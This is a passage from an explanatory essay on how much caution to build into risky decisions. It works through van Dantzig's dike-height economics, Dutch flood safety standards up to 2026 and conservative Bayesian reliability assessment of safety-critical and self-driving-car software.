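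The shared error in the third row comes from the hydrologists, who think there is an 80% chance that extreme floods have a probability of 0.5% at every site and a 20% chance that the figure is 3%. The best estimate is still 1%, so nothing changes for a firm with one warehouse. But if the true figure is 3%, all 10,000 warehouses are riskier than expected, and owning more of them doesn't reduce that risk. The policy again improves the worst years, but only by about 0.5, and it still costs 1.2.

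Even a weak link between losses greatly limits pooling. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, then n decisions smooth out luck only as well as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 1%, 10,000 decisions are equivalent to 99, and no number of decisions is equivalent to more than 100.

Pooling also reduces risk slowly when the tail is heavy. If the chance of a loss larger than x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^1.5, the average of 10,000 independent losses still varies about 1/22 as much as a single loss, instead of 1/100. A simple check is how much of the mean comes from the rarest outcomes. For the flood firm, the 1% chance of an extreme flood accounts for 1.0 of the mean loss of 2.2.

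Repeating a risk many times makes the total harm more predictable without making it acceptable. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a technical fault that kills about 1 in 100,000 drivers a year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, a death is unlikely in any given year. If it sells 10 million, about 100 people die every year, and the public may object even though the risk to each driver is the same.

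### Losses that can't be undone

Irreversibility can justify caution even for someone who uses the best estimate and cares only about the mean outcome. Suppose a town can gain 10 by building on a marsh, but there is a 30% chance that the marsh absorbs floodwater, in which case building causes a loss of 15. A survey will show in a year whether the marsh absorbs floodwater, and waiting for it reduces the gain to 9.

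If the buildings are permanent, building now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, because the town builds only if the survey shows that the marsh isn't needed. But if the town could remove the buildings after a bad survey for a total loss of 1, building now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7, so the town shouldn't wait.

This argument for waiting holds only if the town will learn something useful in the meantime. If no survey is coming, the town should build now, even if the buildings are permanent. Waiting can also be irreversible, since a town that delays raising its dike may flood before the work starts.

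Some losses also make recovery harder. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) pointed out that a country that loses more land to the sea has fewer resources for reclaiming it. At some unknown point the land can never be reclaimed, and the loss jumps. He left this out of his formula because he could estimate neither its probability nor its cost.

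### Balancing a dike against a flood

Van Dantzig advised the Dutch government after the flood of February 1953, which killed over 1,800 people and broke the dikes in 67 places. He looked for the dike height that minimizes the cost of the dike plus the expected damage from future floods, whereas engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record.

In the simplest version, raising a dike by X metres costs k per metre. The annual chance of a flood falls from p₀ to p₀e^(−αX), where α describes how quickly higher water becomes rarer. Each flood does damage V, and δ is the interest rate minus the rate at which the value of the protected property grows. Apart from fixed costs, the total is

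kX + p₀Ve^(−αX) ÷ δ.

The total is lowest when the last centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents, which gives

X = (1/α) × ln(αp₀V ÷ δk).

Suppose a hypothetical area has a 1 in 250 chance of flooding each year, a flood would cause €10 billion of damage, raising the dike costs €50 million a metre, and δ is 2%. Van Dantzig's group estimated that each extra 25 centimetres of height at Hook of Holland halved the chance that the sea would reach it, which makes α about 2.77. The best increase in dike height is then 1.70 metres. It costs €85 million, cuts the annual chance of a flood to about 1 in 27,700, and leaves expected future damage with a present value of €18 million.

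Caution is fairly cheap here because the dike's height rises only with the logarithm of the weight given to damage. Counting damage at four times its value adds just 50 centimetres to the dike. This raises building costs by €25 million and lowers expected damage by €13.5 million, so the caution costs a net €11.5 million and cuts the chance of a flood by 75%. If extreme water levels had a heavier tail, the same 50 centimetres would reduce that chance by less.

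Van Dantzig was unsure of nearly all his constants. When he used the least favourable realistic value for each, he got a dike height of 6.73 metres for Central Holland. He called that combination "rather pessimistic" and thought roughly 6 metres would be safe enough. In his formula, adding the extra 73 centimetres is equivalent to counting damage at nearly seven times its value.

He had already doubled the material damage to allow for lives, cultural losses and the disruption a flood causes. That doubling alone adds about 27 centimetres to the dike height. He thought the authorities should choose this multiplier, and he warned that part of their decision was already hidden in the scientists' choice of constants. He also doubted that a country faces enough comparable disasters for averages to be a good guide, and used expected damage mainly to keep the analysis simple. His doubt is reasonable,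 because if each of the 53 large areas that dikes protect in the Netherlands had a 1 in 4,000 chance of flooding each year, the whole country would average only about 1.3 such floods a century.

### Four ways to set the level

A planner could design the hypothetical dike more cautiously by replacing the best estimate of the flood chance with an upper 95% confidence limit, which we can suppose is four times the best estimate. The planner could also cap the flood chance at 1 in 100,000 and choose the height with the best mean outcome among those that meet the cap.

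The planner could also put some weight w on the 95% CVaR of yearly damage, which is the average damage in the worst 5% of years, and the rest on the mean. Floods are much rarer than 1 year in 20, so the worst 5% of years include all of them, and the CVaR is 20 times the mean. The weighted total is therefore 1 + 19w times the mean, or about 4 times the mean when w is 16%.

A fourth method is to plot the frontier between mean outcome and flood chance and pick a point on it. Starting from the height with the best mean outcome, the first extra 25 centimetres halves the flood chance and worsens the mean by €3.5 million. The next 25 centimetres halves the chance again for another €8 million, and the 25 after that halves it once more for €10.2 million. A planner who stops after 50 centimetres accepts the second of these trades but not the third.

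Each method implies a rate at which the decision-maker trades mean outcome for tail reliability. At a height of 2.20 metres, the last centimetre costs €500,000 and prevents €125,000 of expected damage. A planner who chooses that height is therefore willing to pay €4 to prevent €1 of expected damage.

| Method | Height added | Paid to prevent €1 of expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean | 1.70 m | €1 |
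| Upper confidence limit, four times the best estimate | 2.20 m | €4 |
| Flood chance capped at 1 in 100,000 | 2.16 m | €3.60 |
| 16% weight on CVaR | 2.20 m | €4 |
| Point chosen on the frontier | 2.20 m | €4 |

The methods agree here only because we chose settings that make them agree. If a flood would do €1 billion of damage instead of €10 billion, the cap still requires a 2.16-metre dike, and the planner pays €36 to prevent €1 of damage. Under the CVaR rule, the rate stays at €4 and the dike height falls to 1.37 metres. A cap suits a government that wants to give everyone the same minimum protection, whatever their property is worth, but the price of that protection can vary widely.

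The confidence limit has a different problem, which is that the rate changes with the quality of the records even when people care about floods as much as before. If better records cut the upper limit from four times the best estimate to twice, the rate falls from €4 to €2. Gotoh and colleagues object that analysts choose confidence levels such as 95% without considering the data or the purpose of the decision, so there is no reason to expect those levels to give good results. They prefer to choose the level from a frontier, and say that the right point on it depends on the decision-maker and the context.

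A frontier at least shows when more caution lowers the mean outcome too much for the tail reliability it adds, as happened for the shop with surging demand. A hedge, such as the contract for returning unsold stock, may then be a better choice than more caution.

### Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands has used both cost–benefit analysis and a cap. Its first legal standards, based on work done after the 1953 flood, ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 for the most important coastal areas. In 2008, a government committee recommended making every standard ten times as strict, mainly because the population and economy had grown. This would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion.

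*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014) describes the cost–benefit study that changed this plan. Eijgenraam had found that van Dantzig's solution was wrong for a growing economy because it returned the dikes to the same flood probability after every upgrade. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam explains that upgrades should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range. The flood probability then has to fall as the property behind a dike becomes more valuable.

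The team calculated when and how much to raise the dikes in all 53 areas. Stricter standards were worthwhile in only three regions and would cost €3.7 billion, €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. They would cut expected annual flood damage from about €300 million to €100 million in 2017, and from €600 million to €200 million in 2050. In 2012 the government accepted the results as a basis for legislation, and the committee's chairman later agreed with them.

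The extra dikes would have prevented some damage, so the price of caution was less than the full €7.8 billion. Their average return in the first year was 1%, or about €78 million, whereas every investment the team recommended returned at least 5.5%. A government that required a return of 5.5% would build the extra dikes immediately only if it counted each euro of expected damage as about €5.50.

The study already included some of the public's dislike of floods in its valuation of losses. It valued preventing one death in a flood at about €6 million, based on a survey, compared with €2.5 million for a death on the road. Multiplying the damage again for the same reason would count that dislike twice.

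An efficient standard estimated at 1 in 2,000 could plausibly be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, although the ranking of areas was robust. The team also treated each area separately. Adding up the areas' expected losses gives a correct national mean even if one storm floods several areas, but it doesn't show how likely such a storm is.

The current standards combine efficiency with a cap on individual risk. Parliament's lower house passed them in 2016, according to the Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016), and they took effect in 2017. By 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. A stretch of dike must meet a stricter standard if a flood there could kill many people, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

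To turn the cap into a standard for a dike, officials have to estimate how many people would escape. Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people still in the area, and half the residents would leave in time. The dike may then fail once in 500 years, because

(1 in 500) × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

If officials cautiously assume that nobody leaves, the standard becomes 1 in 1,000.

Such assumptions are now causing a dispute. In a January 2026 letter to parliament, the infrastructure minister proposed relaxing the standards for several stretches of dike (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma*, 2026). On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the standard would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The minister's reasons were that earlier assumptions about evacuation had been conservative and that newer flood models predict fewer deaths in some areas. The cap of 1 in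 100,000 would stay.

The letter argues that unnecessarily strict standards take money from dikes that urgently need work. Of the 1,400 kilometres that need strengthening by 2050, only 230 meet the standard so far, and costs are rising faster than inflation. A March note from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) reports that local officials on the islands wanted a separate standard and that a motion in parliament asked the government to wait. In June, another letter, the ministry's *Aanpassing normering waterveiligheid en gesprekken Waddeneilanden* (2026), acknowledged unrest in the region but said the change was still planned.

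Progress towards the cap is slow. About 80% of people had the minimum protection in 2020, and the government expects 83% to have it in 2030, according to the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2026*. The next edition, *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), keeps the 2050 goal but calls for more intensive work.

### Replacing margin with evidence

Better evidence can reduce the margin a decision-maker needs. Assessors of safety-critical software can calculate the reduction with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then use whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs makes the software look worst after testing.

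Suppose software that shuts down a reactor has passed k tests without failing, and the assessor wants to know whether it will work the next m times. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that it will is

(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1).

To be 99% sure of the next 46 uses, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, keep the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, but don't specify how the probability is spread within each range. The assessor gives a probability of 1 in a million to failure rates up to 1 in a million, about 1 in 10,000 to rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the remaining 99.99% to higher rates.

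The researchers prove that the worst case can be found by placing all of each range's probability at a single point, which reduces the search from every possible distribution to three numbers. If the software has never failed, one failure rate gives the worst result, because a lower rate would make future failures less likely and a higher one would make the clean record less likely. In any range entirely above or below this rate, the worst-case prior puts the probability at the end nearest to it.

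In this example the most damaging rate is about 1 in 4,200, and the worst-case prior gives it 99.99% of the probability. The uniform prior spreads the same probability over rates all the way up to certain failure, and a few thousand successful tests rule out nearly all of them. The worst-case prior therefore requires about ten times as many tests:

| Claim | Tests needed, uniform prior | Tests needed, worst-case prior |
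|---|---|---|
| 99.0% chance of no failure in 46 uses | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90.2% chance of no failure in 500 uses | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82.2% chance of no failure in 1,000 uses | 4,602 | 51,882 |

Strong evidence about how engineers built the software can replace most of this testing. Suppose it justified 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. By the same method, about 320 successful tests would support the claim about the next 46 uses, fewer than under the uniform prior. But the claim would depend almost entirely on that 90%. Because the prior specifies nothing else about the failure rate, a single failure would also reduce the worst-case probability to zero, and no number of later successes could raise it again.

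*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), by the same researchers, applies the method to self-driving cars. Its example is a program that monitors a car's driving decisions and intervenes when it detects danger. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the program errs in at most 1.09 of every 10 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that its error rate is below a looser limit b.

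This means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.11. In the worst case, the program either only just meets the original target or has an error rate just above b. Each correct decision then favours the first possibility slightly, and the number needed is about

ln(2.11) ÷ (b − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰).

For a limit of 1 in a billion, that is about 840 million decisions without an error. An assessor who started out only 50% confident would need about 3.3 billion.

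An assessment that seems cautious can be too optimistic if the records lack detail. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none, but some logs record only that it failed. In one comparison, the program made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who considered the type of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it.

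That comparison assumes that the evidence rules out extremely low rates for each type of error. Without such evidence, the worst-case prior can assign a good program a zero chance of missing a danger. A single miss then proves that the program is bad, and the assessor can never regain confidence.

More testing also helps less if the results aren't independent. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who suspects that easy driving conditions might persist and produce long runs of success. As the error-free record grew, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero, because even an unreliable program could have such a record if the roads had stayed easy.
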